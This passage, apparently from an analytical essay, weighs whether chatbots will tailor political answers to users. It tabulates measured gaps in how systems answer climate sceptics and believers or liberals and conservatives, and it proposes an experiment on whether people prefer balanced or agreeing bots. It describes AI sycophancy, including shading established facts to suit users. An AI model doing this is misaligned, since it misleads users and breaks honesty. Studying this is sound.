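| Tilt towards the user's party with memory on | 0.10 standard deviations | CITP Blog | Growth from one election to the next |
| Outright voting advice in people's own accounts | 2 of 576 answers | CITP Blog | Frequent advice that matches the user's party |
| Gap between answers to climate sceptics and believers | Under 0.2 points out of 10 in four of six systems | Timoneda | A gap in systems that now hold firm |
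| Gap between GPT's answers to liberals and conservatives on abortion | 3.6 points out of 10 | Timoneda | A wider gap, or similar gaps on more subjects |
| Approval lost by balanced answers | Under 10 per cent on average | Stray and colleagues | Losses like those on abortion across many issues |

The climate row is the most serious of these. A chatbot that adapts its opinions to the user is no longer even-handed, but adapting established facts also makes it inaccurate, and accuracy is what competition was supposed to protect best.

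Changes in the companies' published rules would be easier to see. OpenAI's rulebook requires an explicit request before a model takes a side. If a later edition let the opinions ChatGPT remembers about a user count as a request, or if ChatGPT offered a conservative or socialist preset, the company would have openly changed its neutral default. A warmer tone or more jokes would not be evidence of that change.

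Nobody has run an experiment that tests the prediction directly. Researchers could give people either a balanced or an agreeing chatbot, equally capable and with the same tone, to use for several months for politics and everything else. Each person would then try the other version and choose which to keep at a realistic subscription price. If most chose the balanced one, companies would have little commercial reason to abandon it. If most chose the agreeing one, neutrality would depend on business customers, regulators and the companies' own restraint.
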